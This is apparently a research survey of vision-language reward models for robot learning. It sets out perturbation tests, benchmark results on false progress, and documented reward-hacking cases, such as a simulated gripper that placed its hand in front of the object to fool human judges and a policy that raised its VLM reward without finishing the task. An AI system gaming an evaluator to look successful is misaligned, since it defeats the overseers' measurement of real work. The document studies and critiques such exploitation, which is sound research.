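The percentage changes depend on where a model's reward scale has its zero. A rise from 0.2 to 0.3 is an increase of 50 percent. Adding 1 to every reward leaves the differences between moments unchanged, but the same rise, now from 1.2 to 1.3, is an increase of only 8 percent. In one button-pressing video, enlarging the image by a quarter changed VIPER's average reward by 314.1 percent, ReWiND's by 42.2 percent, Diffusion Reward's by 33.5 percent and DiTaR's by 1.4 percent. VIPER's scores are logarithms of probabilities and have no natural zero, so its 314.1 percent probably reflects the scale as much as the model's sensitivity.

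The shift would be more informative if it were compared with the change produced by a step of the task. If grasping the cube raises a model's estimate by 0.2 and switching on a lamp raises it by 0.1, the lamp has half the effect of the grasp. This ratio would stay the same if the model's estimates were rescaled, and an engineer could use it to judge whether the lamp matters.

Differences in training data also complicate the comparison. Li and colleagues trained the rival models themselves, following the released code. For the simulated tasks, the rivals learned from expert videos of those tasks. DiTaR learned from a large mixture, 95 percent of it real robot video from three collections with different robots and camera positions. Such variety can make a network less sensitive to viewpoint, even without DiTaR's special processing. It would also help explain why DiTaR shifted so much less on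 real videos than on MetaWorld, which made up only 2.5 percent of its training data. To separate the effect of the data from that of the processing, someone would have to train all four models on the same videos.

Teams that propose a new reward model usually run these tests themselves, and they choose the visual changes, the recordings and the competing models. Their results may still be right, but the ranking of the models is less certain than the finding that ReWiND, VIPER and Diffusion Reward all shift by tens of percent under some ordinary changes of camera or light.

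### Changes in the middle of an execution

Li and colleagues changed the camera or light for a whole video at a time, so their percentages cannot measure how much of the shift would count as false progress, though the curves for single videos give some indication. With the enlarged image, VIPER's reward was lower and Diffusion Reward's was higher over much of the execution. ReWiND's estimates still rose as the robot advanced but stayed below those for the original video. On a ManiSkill video, a second camera lowered ReWiND's reward over most of the execution.

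If most of ReWiND's shift is a steady offset, it would largely cancel in a reward based on increases in the progress estimate. ReWiND's own system adds up the estimates, so the offset would lower the reward at every step, but the total reduction would be similar whichever actions the robot chose, at least in executions of equal length. A 42 percent shift might therefore do little harm to training.

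Whether a visual change raises or lowers the score also matters when the change happens partway through the execution. An increase rewards the robot immediately, while a decrease penalizes it first, and the robot recovers the loss when the original view returns. The size of the shift alone doesn't distinguish these cases.

Zhou and colleagues, whose embedding map showed CLIP images grouping by viewpoint instead of by task, took one flawless simulated execution and switched randomly between camera viewpoints every five steps. Although the robot was making steady progress, the raw image-and-text reward swung sharply as the viewpoint changed. If a robot were rewarded for increases in this signal, each upward swing beyond its real advance would be false progress. The reward from an encoder they had retrained to separate the scene from the viewpoint stayed close to its normal course.

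They present this result as curves without measurements, so readers cannot compare the size of a swing with the reward for pressing the button. The encoder was also one of the smaller versions of CLIP, and a larger model's reward might swing less. In the work of Rocamonde and colleagues, a simulated humanoid learned its poses only with the largest public version. The retrained encoder had learned from 500 images of the same simulator under many camera positions, so the test images were not very different from its training images.

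Switching randomly between viewpoints is also a harsh test. It changes the picture far more than the camera jitter and calibration errors that Zhou and colleagues have in mind. Wrist cameras also move a long way during an execution, but they move smoothly and in step with the arm.

A milder test could reuse an existing method. Li and colleagues scrambled only the middle third of some videos and measured how well the drop in reward identified the scrambled section, with 0.5 being chance and 1 being perfect. On MetaWorld, DiTaR scored 0.95 when frames moved by up to two places and 1.00 when neighbouring frames were shuffled. On ManiSkill, it scored 0.83 and 0.94 respectively. They used this method only to test frame order. Dimming the light over the same middle third would show how much a model's reward rises or falls when the light changes and when it changes back.

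### Recordings of success

In *RARM*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) made four edited versions of a video of a two-armed robot folding a shirt. RARM is a reward model that matches short clips of an execution to a single demonstration and gives reward only for advances it estimates with high confidence. One version had white spots and halos added to imitate glare, another was tinted green, a third had a black box covering part of the image, and the last had its perspective warped as if the camera had turned and tilted. RARM estimated the progress of each edited video against a different, unedited demonstration, and in all four cases the estimate stayed near a straight line from start to finish.

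All four edits used the same successful execution, so each was tested only once. If glare ruined RARM's estimates in half of all executions, a test on one video would miss the problem half of the time. One trial without a failure is compatible, at the 95 percent confidence level, with any failure rate up to 95 percent. Ten independent trials without a failure would lower that limit to 26 percent.

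The comparison did not include a rival model or a measured error either. The green tint was also moderately similar to RARM's training data, which included clips with random colour changes. Yang and colleagues expect the model to become less reliable under large changes of viewpoint or scene.

Another limitation, which also applies to the DiTaR and switching-camera tests, is that the recordings show successful executions, so the correct progress estimate rises from beginning to end. A model that only counted frames would produce a perfect line for all four edited shirt videos. RARM also holds its estimate at the previous value when it finds no confident match. An edit that disrupted the matching would therefore tend to appear as missing progress, and the test would be unlikely to reveal cases where the model reports progress that did not occur.

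A recording in which the arm stays still, the cube lies on the table, and a lamp comes on halfway through would be far more revealing. The correct reward is zero at every step, so any positive reward is false progress. Failed executions would also help, because a reward model should give no further reward after the point of failure, however the lighting changes.

An older study, *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, did include failures. Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023) trained Flamingo, a vision-language model, to answer whether a robot had completed a task. They compared its answers with human judgements of real robot executions, using camera viewpoints and distractor objects that were absent from its training. They weighted successes and failures equally, so a detector that always answered "yes" would do no better than chance. They report that the Flamingo detector handled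 these changes better than detectors built for the particular setting. Because the detector judges whole executions, the results do not show how a reward changes from step to step, but the same scoring method would work just as well for progress estimates.

### Edited images and real changes

An image edit can reproduce a camera's rotation almost perfectly, but a sideways move hardly at all. If the camera turns on the spot, warping the old picture gives the new one, except for a strip at the edge that the old picture did not contain. If the camera moves sideways, nearby objects shift more than distant ones. With a move of 10 centimetres, an object one metre away shifts by 5.7 degrees and an object two metres away by 2.9 degrees. The move also hides some parts of the scene and reveals others, which no warp can reproduce because the old picture does not contain the newly visible parts.

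A knocked tripod usually both rotates and shifts position, but the perspective warp in the shirt test simulates only the rotation. The altered views of real robots in the DiTaR tests presumably also came from image processing, since a finished recording cannot be filmed again.

Simulators do not have this limitation. When Li and colleagues rendered the same ManiSkill executions from a second camera, ReWiND's reward changed by 18.5 percent overall and DiTaR's by 3.2 percent. This test is stronger evidence about the effect of moving a camera than any image warp, although simulated images are cleaner than real ones. Labs could repeat the test on real robots at little cost by filming each execution with two fixed cameras and scoring both videos.

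Edited lighting has a similar weakness. A green tint changes the whole picture uniformly, while a real desk lamp brightens one side of the cube, puts a highlight on the gripper and casts a shadow that moves with the arm. A model could pass every tint test and still respond to shadows, which are the part of the lighting that the robot can control.

### Distractors and background motion

The recent tests of DiTaR, RARM and Zhou and colleagues' encoder vary the camera and the lighting, and one edit covers part of the image with a black box. None of them adds an object to the table or has someone walk behind it, although Li and colleagues name background distractors among the things that can mislead a reward. The real-robot trials with RARM included background clutter and lighting changes, but nobody varied these separately, so the trials do not show how much each affected the reward.

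Two studies from 2024 tested reward models less directly, by altering the scene and then measuring how well a robot learned. In *Video-Language Critic*, Alakuijala, McLean and colleagues (2024) darkened six simulated tasks and added random noise to every pixel. The policy received object positions directly from the simulator, so only the reward model relied on the dark, noisy images. Learning got somewhat worse on two tasks and stayed the same on the other four.

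Their system had two safeguards that make this result look better than the raw scores might. It subtracted the first score of each execution from all later ones, which removes any constant effect of darkness. It also added a true reward for success, with fifty times the weight of the learned reward. The success rate could therefore stay unchanged even if the reward model responded strongly to darkness.

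Distractors hurt performance more in the other study, by Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024). *Adapt2Reward* trained simulated robots with a reward model that had learned from human videos and from both successful and failed robot executions, and compared it with Concept2Robot, an earlier method that uses a video classifier as the reward. The table gives success rates in percent, with the change from the unaltered scene in percentage points.

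| Change to the scene | Task | Adapt2Reward | Concept2Robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| New viewpoint | Push box from left to right | 91 (+5) | 86 (−5) |
| New viewpoint | Push box onto book | 81 (−12) | 54 (−37) |
| New viewpoint | Move book up | 97 (−2) | 89 (−6) |
| New viewpoint | Move book down | 100 (0) | 95 (−5) |
| Added objects | Push box from left to right | 66 (−20) | 37 (−54) |
| Added objects | Push box onto book | 61 (−32) | 39 (−52) |
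| Added objects | Move box away from box | 99 (+2) | 53 (−44) |
| Added objects | Move box closer to box | 91 (+4) | 71 (−19) |

On the two pushing tasks tested with both changes, adding objects lowered both methods' success rates more than changing the viewpoint did. The reward model may have responded to the wrong object or to a more crowded picture. But an extra object can also block the robot, making the task itself harder, and then even a perfect reward would not restore the old success rate. Adding the same objects to recordings of finished executions, out of the arm's reach, would separate reward errors from added difficulty, because the robot's path would stay the same and only the score could change.

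## Tests on recordings of real robots: hidden objects and misleading motion

Most perturbation tests use recordings of success, but RRM-Bench-1K focuses on failures that look like success. The benchmark, which Liang and colleagues published with their survey of reward models, contains 1,117 videos of real robots attempting 52 tasks. The robots ran learned policies and made their own mistakes, such as wiping a table without removing the stain or pressing a switch without flipping it.

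The benchmark's recordings of real robots are realistic, but they don't isolate individual visual changes. The arm, its shadow and the objects all move together, and nobody changed the lighting or the background separately. The results can therefore show that a reward model credited a failure, but not which visual feature was responsible.

### The recordings and their labels

The videos come from RoboChallenge, a platform that runs policies on standardized tasks, and show five types of robot, three single-arm and two dual-arm. Up to three cameras filmed each execution, and each camera's video counts separately. Some footage also appears again with an instruction that covers only part of the task. The number of distinct executions is therefore much smaller than 1,117. Liang and colleagues describe 73 executions as more than a third of the total, so there were fewer than 220.

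For each execution, annotators marked when the robot completed, failed or undid part of the task. A program then converted these events into a task-state score over time, which falls when the robot loses progress. A separate label records whether each camera's view is enough to judge the task. The view is sufficient in 715 videos, partial in 374 and insufficient in 28.

Liang and colleagues grouped the difficult cases into four suites.

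| Suite | What happens | Example | Correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action–Effect | The motion looks right but has no effect | The robot wipes with an empty gripper | Score it below an execution that achieves the effect |
| Semantic/Ordered Constraint | The object, the destination or the order is wrong | The robot releases a product into the wrong basket | Score it below a correct execution |
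| Persistence/Reversal | The robot achieves something and then loses it | The robot knocks over the shelf it has been filling | Lower the score when the loss occurs |
| Visibility | The camera does not show the decisive part | A wrist camera faces the front of a drawer while the robot puts something inside | Abstain, or report more uncertainty |

### The pair-style test

The study covers 27 evaluators: 19 reward models for robots, 7 general-purpose vision-language models, and Jev 1.14, which outputs probabilities over fixed answers. The study gave the general-purpose models and Jev a pair-style test, similar to the task of a before-and-after comparator.

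The test takes one image per second from a video. The model receives the task instruction and two neighbouring images, labelled "before" and "after", without a timestamp, a camera name or any earlier image. In the prompt, the model is instructed to ignore irrelevant changes of appearance, compare the physical state of the task, take account of anything the robot has lost, and not treat the passage of time as evidence of progress. It must answer +1 for progress or −1 for a setback. It cannot answer "unchanged" or "cannot tell", so when the images are ambiguous, it has to choose the better-supported answer. Its answer is correct if the task-state score moved in the same direction.

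The models made the errors reported below despite the instruction about appearance changes. Nobody repeated the test without that instruction, so its effect is unknown.

The general-purpose models and Jev also took a sequence-style test, in which they received all of a video's images in order and rated how complete the task was in each one. They could give neighbouring images the same rating. Liang and colleagues ran each robot reward model through its own interface and, for most of them, checked whether the model's estimate rose or fell from one second to the next.

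The main results count only the 17,381 one-second steps in which the task state changed. The correct answer for each of these steps is +1 or −1, so the lack of an "unchanged" option is not a problem for them. However, the results exclude the steps in which the task state did not change, where any positive reward would be false progress.

### Comparison with a predictor that always answers "rising"

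The task state rose in 90.2 percent of the counted steps, so a program that ignored the images and always answered "rising" would be right that often. The most accurate of the 27 evaluators, GPT-6.1 Sol in the pair-style test, reached only 86.5 percent.

The constant predictor never detects a setback, but its accuracy doesn't show this, so Liang and colleagues also calculated an F1 score for each direction. For falls, precision is the share of predicted falls that were real, and recall is the share of real falls that the evaluator predicted. F1 combines the two and is high only if both are high. Macro-F1 is the average of the rising and falling F1 scores.

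| Evaluator | Rising F1 | Falling F1 | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol, pair style | 0.925 | 0.340 | 0.632 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, pair style | 0.913 | 0.329 | 0.621 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, pair style | 0.912 | 0.294 | 0.603 |
| VLAC-Cut | 0.919 | 0.272 | 0.596 |
| Robo-Dopamine 3B, one camera | 0.566 | 0.202 | 0.384 |
| Robo-Dopamine 2.0 4B, one camera | 0.724 | 0.242 | 0.483 |
| Always "rising" | 0.949 | 0 | 0.474 |

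GPT-6.1 Sol detected 35.5 percent of the falls, and about two thirds of the falls it reported were actually advances. VLAC-Cut, a newer relative of VLAC that learned from failed executions as well, did best among the single-camera robot reward models. Nine of the 18 models in that group had a lower Macro-F1 than the constant predictor.

Robo-Dopamine was at a disadvantage in the single-camera runs because it is designed to take three camera views and a goal picture, but it received the same view three times and a blank goal picture. Tan and colleagues had reported much better results from their own tests. The larger version of their model correctly judged the outcome of 151 out of 180 real executions with one camera, and 167 with several cameras. Those tests required judging only the outcome of a whole execution, which is easier than judging every second of it.

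The labels also explain some of the low falling scores. Of the 1,702 falls, 863 mark the end of a failed attempt, because the labelling program grants temporary credit during an attempt and withdraws it if the attempt fails. A reward model that gave no credit for a grasp until the robot held the object would disagree with these labels without being wrong. Another 704 falls follow a dropped object or a failed release, and those labels are less open to dispute.

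Evaluators were much better at ranking finished executions. In 28 tasks with executions of differing quality, GPT-6.1 Sol gave its highest final score to the most complete execution 85 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent for a random choice. RoboReward-4B, a reward model that grades an execution from 1 to 5, had the lowest falling F1 of all the robot models, at 0.072. Yet 93 percent of the tenth of executions it ranked highest were fully complete, compared with 47 percent of a random selection. An engineer could therefore use it to select good recordings for training, but it would be of little use as an image-difference reward because its grade stayed the same in 73 percent of the steps.

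### Motion without effect

In one recording from the Action–Effect suite, a robot goes through the motion of watering a plant, but the plant gets no water, and the can later tips over. Liang and colleagues plotted nine evaluators' scores for this recording. After the failed watering, the scores from six evaluators, including Claude Opus 5.5, stayed level or rose, and the scores from the other three fell.

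A comparison outside the main results gives the clearest evidence that the models count motion itself as progress. Besides the task-state score, Liang and colleagues computed an action-history score, which counts completed actions whether or not they bring the task closer to its goal. In the 922 steps where the action history advanced but the task state did not, GPT-6.1 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 answered "+1" (progress) 9 to 10 percentage points more often than in steps where neither score changed. The forced choice cannot explain the gap, because the models had to choose between +1 and −1 in both groups.

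Three of the robot reward models, Flora-Rewarder, VLAC-Cut and SOLE-R1, showed no such gap. This is little reassurance, because they predicted rises in 52, 72 and 51 percent, respectively, of the steps in which the task state was falling. Robometer did so in 74 percent.

False credit can last until the end of an execution. For each evaluator, Liang and colleagues counted how many of the 34 failed executions in the first two suites had a final score at least as high as the median for fully completed executions of the same task.

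| Evaluator | Failures scored like a typical success |
|---|---|
| Flora-Rewarder | 3% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, sequence style | 6% |
| Robometer | 9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, sequence style | 12% |
| VLAC-Cut | 50% |
| Robo-Dopamine 3B | 56% |
| VLAC-8B | 72% |

With so few executions, the difference between 3 and 12 percent is only three failures and could easily be chance, but the difference between the top and bottom of the table is too large to be. VLAC-Cut detected falls better than any other robot model with one camera, yet its place in the table suggests that detecting setbacks as they happen doesn't guarantee a low score for a failed result.

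*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) describes similar mistakes by Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a 2025 vision-language model that Google DeepMind trained on robot data. The model graded robots' attempts at tasks from 1 to 5. It gave a 5 to a robot that was told to pull out a drawer but never gripped the handle properly, so the drawer stayed shut. It gave a 2 to an attempt in which the robot did open the drawer. It also gave a 5 to a robot that was supposed to put a toy monkey on a towel but ended with the toy still hanging from its gripper above the towel.

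When Lee and colleagues asked the model to describe the videos, it described the fingers closing around the handle and the arm pulling the box back in the first one. It described the third robot as placing the toy on the towel. In both cases, the model described how the movement usually ends. The descriptions came from a separate prompt, so they may not reflect how the model arrived at its grades. Lee and colleagues also chose these examples to illustrate errors, and three examples can't show how common such errors are. On their benchmark of 2,831 graded executions, the model's grades were off by 0.91 on average.

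They also used the model's grades to train a real robot arm. Its success rate on the monkey task rose from 5 percent to 10 percent, compared with 75 percent when a person supplied the reward. Inaccurate grades evidently held back learning, but the experiment does not show that the robot learned to stop above the towel because hovering there received a grade of 5. RRM-Bench-1K offers even less evidence on this, since nobody trained a policy on its scores.

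### Misplaced objects and lost progress

The models were more likely to treat a dropped object as a setback than an object put in the wrong place, which they usually counted as progress. All seven general-purpose models predicted a decrease in progress 10 to 36 percentage points more often in steps with a drop or failed release than they did overall. After a placement at a wrong destination, the difference was never more than 4 points. In one recording, a robot released a product into the wrong basket, and Claude Opus 5.5's estimate rose to full completion. Robometer and the smaller VLAC did better on wrong placements, with a difference of 19 points, but no robot model detected more than half of them. Only 54 steps had wrong placements, so the percentages for those steps are rough.

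Evaluators responded better when a robot lost something it had already achieved. Robometer detected 55 percent of these losses, and the larger Robo-Dopamine 2.0 model detected 68 percent. But all 66 steps came from just seven executions, so a few striking accidents may account for much of the result. In one accident, a robot swept a shelf and the book on it off a table. Scores from five of nine evaluators dropped to 0.05 or below, while scores from two ended higher than before the accident.

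In one recording, a robot arranging flowers failed three times before two flowers stayed in the vase. Claude Opus 5.5's estimate of task progress rose each time the robot carried a flower and fell when the carrying stopped, whether or not the flower stayed in the vase. The estimate ended near zero although half of the task was done. A robot rewarded for increases in this estimate would earn reward for carrying flowers and lose it for letting go of them.

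Elapsed time is another misleading cue. Liang and colleagues examined the 131 executions in which the task suffered setbacks or remained unfinished. For 17 of the 27 evaluators, the output correlated more strongly with elapsed time than with the task state in most of these executions. This happened in 75 percent of the executions for Robometer and 39 percent for GPT-6.1 Sol. The typical difference between the two correlations was small, at most 0.05, so the outputs were not just tracking elapsed time. But a common test of reward models, which checks whether scores rise in the order of the frames, cannot detect this problem, because a score based only on elapsed time would pass it perfectly.

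### When the camera misses the object

To measure the effect of a poor view, Liang and colleagues scored the same executions from two cameras. One camera showed enough to judge the task. Of the 347 videos from the other camera, all but six showed only part of the task, and those six showed too little to judge it. Both videos of each execution covered the same seconds and had the same task-state labels. The table gives Macro-F1, with the general-purpose models tested in sequence style.

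| Evaluator | Sufficient view | Reduced view |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.618 | 0.557 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.559 | 0.491 |
| VLAC-Cut | 0.588 | 0.561 |
| Robometer | 0.582 | 0.527 |
| RynnValue-8B | 0.570 | 0.441 |
| Robo-Dopamine 3B | 0.399 | 0.356 |
| Robo-Dopamine 2.0 4B | 0.514 | 0.452 |
| SOLE-R1 | 0.494 | 0.498 |

The reduced view lowered the scores of 24 of the 26 evaluators. RynnValue-8B, which estimates the seconds left until completion, was one of the two that lost the most, with a drop of 0.129. Most of the others had modest losses, partly because the reduced view still contains some of the evidence and partly because many evaluators were not very accurate to begin with.

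This comparison uses real cameras, unlike edits that cover or warp an image. The cameras differ in angle and distance as well as in what is hidden from view, and one may sit on the robot's wrist, so some of the loss could come from an unfamiliar viewpoint.

Macro-F1 also combines two kinds of error with opposite effects on training. The evaluator may give too little reward for a hidden success or too much for a hidden failure. In one successful execution, a robot opened a drawer, put a bottle opener inside and closed it. Claude Opus 5.5's final estimate was 1.00 from the front camera, which showed every step, but 0.04 from the wrist camera, which showed only the front of the drawer. Underestimating hidden successes in this way rewards the robot for keeping the object visible. Only overestimating hidden failures gives a robot a reason to block the view, as some robots have learned to do.

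### When no camera view shows the task

Twenty-two videos contain no visible evidence of the task. In the pair-style test, six of the seven general-purpose models still output "+1" for 55 to 99 percent of the steps in these videos, and Jev 1.14 did so for 96 percent.

These figures exaggerate the problem because the test forced the models to guess. The task was advancing out of sight in 182 of the 194 steps, so "+1" was the sensible guess. In the sequence-style test, where a model could repeat its previous rating, the general-purpose models' ratings rose in at most 7.2 percent of the steps. When the reward is based on rating increases, an unchanged rating is the right response to an uninformative picture because it produces a reward of zero. But the benchmark counts an unchanged rating as an error because it compares ratings with the hidden task state. Liang and colleagues acknowledge this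 and recommend scoring such views separately.

Flora-Rewarder, VLAC-Cut and SOLE-R1 were not restricted to +1 or −1, but their estimates still rose in 60 to 66 percent of the steps. This is better evidence of false credit than the pair-style answers, but the test records only the direction of a change, not its size. Flora-Rewarder's score can take almost any value between 0 and 1, so it will nearly always move slightly up or down, and an increase of 0.001 counts as much as one of 0.3.

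None of the 27 evaluators could indicate that the view was insufficient. The closest feature Liang and colleagues found is in ProgressLM, which can output "unanswerable", but it does so when a scene does not match a reference demonstration, not when the camera misses the object. RARM holds its estimate when it finds no confident match, so it might handle missing views better, but nobody has tested it against labels of what the camera shows.

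If a reward model could abstain, the designer would still have to decide what reward the robot should get when it does. One option is to keep the last estimate and give no reward until the object is visible again. The robot would then receive the full reward for hidden progress, but late. Penalties for hidden losses would also be delayed. Suppose the estimate is 0.8 when the arm covers the cube, and the cube then slides out of the bowl. The estimate stays at 0.8 until the arm moves away, and if the execution ends first, the robot keeps the credit. A designer could prevent this by requiring a clear view of the object at the end.

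### What extra cameras recover

Another camera can often show what the first one misses. Liang and colleagues gave five robot reward models the original camera's view in the main input slot and views from the other cameras in the remaining slots. On videos of robot runs recorded with three cameras, this raised Macro-F1 by 0.072 to 0.101 for the four versions of Robo-Dopamine and by 0.048 for SOLE-R1. When the cameras were properly synchronized, all five models did better with a reduced main view plus the other views than with a single sufficient view.

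The single-camera runs put Robo-Dopamine at a disadvantage by filling all its image slots with the same image, which explains part of its gain from extra cameras. Even with extra cameras, the smaller Robo-Dopamine 2.0 model reached a falling F1 of only 0.316 across all the videos.

How a model combines the views also matters. Flora-Rewarder, which receives them as tiles in a single picture, did not improve. GPT-6.1 Sol received three separate images for each moment in the pair-style test, and on 205 sets of synchronized videos its Macro-F1 rose from 0.635 to 0.727 and its falling F1 from 0.348 to 0.514. A majority vote among its answers for the three separate views would have scored 0.048 lower, so the model was combining information across the images.

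GPT-6.1 Sol gained almost as much, 0.086, on the sets in which each of the three cameras already showed enough to judge the task. Extra cameras therefore also help in ways other than revealing hidden objects. A second angle may make it easier to tell whether a gripper is touching a handle or is only in front of it. The gain was smaller for GPT-5.6 Terra (0.042) and Gemini 3.8 Flash (0.022). In the sequence-style test, a majority vote beat the combined input for all four general-purpose models that Liang and colleagues compared.

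Adding cameras also introduces a new source of irrelevant variation. On 18 sets of recordings, Liang and colleagues changed which camera filled the main slot and checked how often each of seven evaluators still predicted the same direction. They also ran the evaluators twice on identical input to measure random variation. Agreement was 10 to 49 percentage points lower after the swap than between the identical runs. For a model that takes all three views, the swap changes only the order of the images, which has nothing to do with the task. A robot cannot change the order of its cameras while performing a task, but an engineer who sets them up differently could change the reward for every step.

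## Reported cases of robots producing a misleading picture

Only training runs in which the reward depends on how a scene looks can show that a robot has learned to earn a false score. A fully documented case would include a reward that rose, a separate measurement showing that the task still failed, and a description of the picture that earned the reward. None of the robot cases below includes all three.

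### A gripper in front of the camera

The best-known case, from OpenAI's blog post *Learning from human preferences* (2017), is a simulated robot that learned to look as if it were grasping an object. The post describes a training method that OpenAI developed with DeepMind's safety team. The robot starts with random movements. From time to time, a person watches two short clips of its behaviour and picks the one closer to the goal. A network learns a reward that explains these choices, and the robot trains on that reward while the person continues to compare new clips.

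The robot was supposed to grasp items, but it instead moved its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp on video. A flat video gives little information about depth, so a hand in front of an object can cover the same part of the image as a hand closed around it. The team added thick white lines to the scene to help the human judges estimate depth.

OpenAI published an animation of the false grasp, so there is little doubt that it happened. However, the post does not report the number of runs, the success rates, or how the team noticed the problem. It also has no measurements from before and after the lines were added.

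The technical paper on the method does not fill these gaps. Christiano, Leike and colleagues, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, tested simulated robots and Atari games, but none of their tasks involved grasping. They do explain how human choices become a reward. The clips lasted one to two seconds, and hired judges typically answered within three to five seconds. If R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards the network assigns to two clips, the predicted probability that a person prefers clip 1 is

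P = exp(R₁) / [exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)].

Suppose judges prefer a clip of a false grasp to a clip of an empty hand in nine out of ten comparisons. Leaving aside a small correction for careless answers, the formula fits these answers best when the false grasp receives ln 9 ≈ 2.2 more reward than the empty hand. The network has no other information about which clip was better, so it learns the judges' mistake as part of the task.

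In the paper's robot tasks, the reward network received measurements from the simulator, and only the human judges watched the clips. If the gripper experiment used the same design, the error came from human perception, not from a network's sensitivity to pixels. The case would still show that a robot can learn to hide an object when hiding it earns reward, but it would be weaker evidence that a vision-language model would give that reward.

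Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) retell the case in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of 26 accounts of unexpected machine behaviour. They add that the judges saw the scene from only one angle; a side view would have shown the gap between the hand and the object. The rest of their account relies on a quotation from the 2017 post, so it is not independent confirmation.

### How trial and error finds a false cue

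A robot can learn what OpenAI describes as a policy that "trick[s] the evaluators" without knowing that a judge or a camera exists. Early in training, it moves almost at random, and in a few executions its arm happens to stop in front of the object. Those executions score slightly higher than the rest, so the learning algorithm makes the actions that led to them more likely. The robot then stops in front of the object more often, each time in a slightly different position. The positions that look most like a grasp score best and become more common, until the robot moves to one of them every time.

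A robot can learn a false behaviour that brings less reward than the real task if the false behaviour happens more often. Suppose, as an invented example, that an untrained robot makes a false grasp by stopping in front of the cube in 20 out of 1,000 attempts, for a reward of 0.3 each, and actually grasps the cube once, for a reward of 1. The total reward is 6 for the false grasps and 1 for the real one. An algorithm that strengthens actions in proportion to their total reward will strengthen the false grasp six times as much.

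The imbalance then makes the robot less likely to discover the better behaviour. If false grasps grow to 90 percent of executions and everything else shrinks in proportion, a real grasp occurs only about once in 10,000 executions. A physical robot may never run that many. Demonstrations help because they make success common from the beginning. If the robot grasped the cube in 100 of the first 1,000 executions, the total reward from real grasps would be 100, compared with 6 from false ones.

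Continued human judgement can correct the reward if the judge recognizes the false grasp. If the judge doesn't, further judgements may make the false grasp more convincing. Once most clips show a hand in front of the object, the judge is often comparing two false grasps, and picking the better-looking one rewards the robot for appearing more convincingly to hold the object.

### A rising reward without a finished task

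A more recent case was measured better, but the misleading picture was not described. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot on Assemble-Nut, a MetaWorld task in which it must pick up a nut and place it on a peg. The reward came from Qwen3-VL-8B, a general-purpose vision-language model with no special training for the task. At every step, the model received the instruction and five frames from the execution so far, and it output 1 if it classified the task as complete and 0 otherwise.

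The robot's learning method first trains one policy to imitate demonstrations, then trains a second by reinforcement learning. At each step, it uses whichever policy proposes the action with the higher expected reward. Even with the demonstrations, the robot never completed the task. Averaged over five runs, its reward from the vision-language model rose during training while the simulator's success signal stayed at zero.

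Gumbsch and colleagues attribute the failure to false positives, in which the model judges an unfinished execution complete. To measure how often this happened, they took three demonstrations per task and cut each one off at every possible point. The table gives the percentage of clips that the model judged complete, before and after the researchers improved the instruction.

| Task | Finished clips, before | Unfinished clips, before | Finished clips, after | Unfinished clips, after |
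|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assemble-Nut | 0.6 | 5.3 | 14.9 | 0 |
| PickPlace-Can | 100 | 26.1 | 68.8 | 0 |
| NutAssembly-Square | 33.3 | 1.4 | 6.7 | 0 |
| Stick-Pull | 0 | 0 | 41.3 | 0 |

On Assemble-Nut, the model rewarded 5.3 percent of unfinished clips but only 0.6 percent of finished ones, so an unfinished clip was almost nine times as likely to earn reward. The false-positive rate comes from demonstrations, in which the robot passes through each stage once, so it may understate the problem in training. There, a robot can return to the stages that earn reward and stay in them, receiving a reward of 1 at every step.

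Two explanations fit these numbers. The false positives may have drawn the robot away from the peg, or the robot may have failed to finish because finishing earned almost no reward. The rising reward shows that the robot found states the model wrongly accepted, but it does not show that the robot would have completed the task without them.

The PickPlace-Can task helps separate the explanations. With the original instruction, the model recognized every finished clip but also counted about a quarter of the unfinished ones as finished, and the policy trained on its rewards struggled to complete the task. With the improved instruction, the model missed almost a third of the finished clips but counted no unfinished ones as finished, and the policy did better. Counting unfinished clips as finished apparently did more harm here than missing finished ones, although the error rates come from only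 three demonstrations.

Gumbsch and colleagues do not identify the visual cue that the Assemble-Nut policy exploited. In their example images, the model classifies the task as successful when the robot has only picked up the nut, so the policy may have learned to lift the nut and hold it. The model would then have counted real progress as completion, not rewarded an irrelevant change. The policy could also have found an arm position that hid the peg. The case is therefore strong evidence that a robot can learn to raise a visual reward without completing the task, but it does not show that the robot did so by causing an irrelevant visual change.

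A second vision-language model produced the improved instructions by rewriting the original wording and keeping the versions that led to fewer mistakes on the demonstrations. Some were odd, such as one for closing a box that asks whether the gripper has lifted the box off the table and whether a green dot is visible on top, but doesn't mention the lid. Yet policies trained with different rewritten instructions reached similar success rates. A loose criterion does not always lead to exploitation, and here the imitation policy probably helped by keeping the robot close to the intended behaviour.

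Gumbsch and colleagues also trained a real robot arm to put a lid on a pot. They measured true success without the camera, by checking whether the gripper ended within a few centimetres of a target. With the original instruction, the vision-language model often gave false positives, and the robot learned a much weaker policy than it did with the true reward. After about 100 executions, the success rate was 20 percent higher with the improved instruction. These results link false positives to poor learning on a physical robot, but Gumbsch and colleagues do not report that the robot learned a particular misleading pose.

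### Success classifiers in real-robot learning

Researchers who train robots with success classifiers have warned since at least 2018 that robots can exploit them. A success classifier is a network that estimates the probability p that an image shows a completed task. A common reward is log p, which is close to zero when p is near 1 and strongly negative when p is near 0.

Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, explain why such a classifier can fail during training. It learns from example images of success and failure, but the robot later reaches states that resemble neither. The classifier still gives these states a probability of success, which is sometimes wrongly high. Because the robot is trained to reach states with high probabilities, it finds those wrongly scored as successes and avoids those wrongly scored as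 failures. Singh and colleagues argue that only a set of failure examples covering every possible state could prevent this in advance.

The experiments in *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (2018) are consistent with this explanation. The researchers trained a classifier to distinguish successful states from states that a random policy had visited, then used it as a fixed reward. The resulting policies failed on two simulated tasks, Ant and Pusher, while the researchers' own method, VICE, did substantially better on both. These failures are only indirect evidence that the policies exploited the classifier, because a classifier can also fail by giving the robot too little guidance.

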